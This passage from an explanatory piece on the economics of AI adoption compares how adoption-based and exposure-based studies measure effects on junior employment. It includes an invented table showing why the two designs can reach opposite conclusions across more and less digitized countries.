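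Adoption studies can disagree too, because they count different firms as adopters. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the available data, notes that some sources capture the work a firm does itself, while others capture what it buys from others. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for everyone but never advertises a job for an AI integrator counts as an adopter in Ramp's records but not in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data.

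Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between firms that adopt AI and other firms a promising direction. They also cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink's 41-country paper for four problems with such comparisons: firms choose whether to adopt, the measures of adoption are poor, firms may act before they adopt, and adoption can change wages and sales at other firms.

The difference between the designs may also explain why the results on digitized economies conflict. In this last invented example, half of the firms in each type of country adopt AI, and employment in less exposed occupations stays the same.

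| Change in junior employment in exposed occupations | Adopters | Non-adopters | Adoption estimate | Exposure estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More digitized country | −5% | 0% | −5 points | −2.5 points |
| Less digitized country | −5% | −4% | −1 point | −4.5 points |

The adoption study finds a larger effect in the more digitized country, while the exposure study finds a larger effect in the less digitized one. This would happen if firms that cannot yet use AI well were delaying hiring until they know what it will do. The outcomes also differ, because Klein Teeselink and Carey count all kinds of job postings, while the 41-country result is about junior employment. Firms in a country can advertise almost as many jobs as before and still employ fewer juniors.
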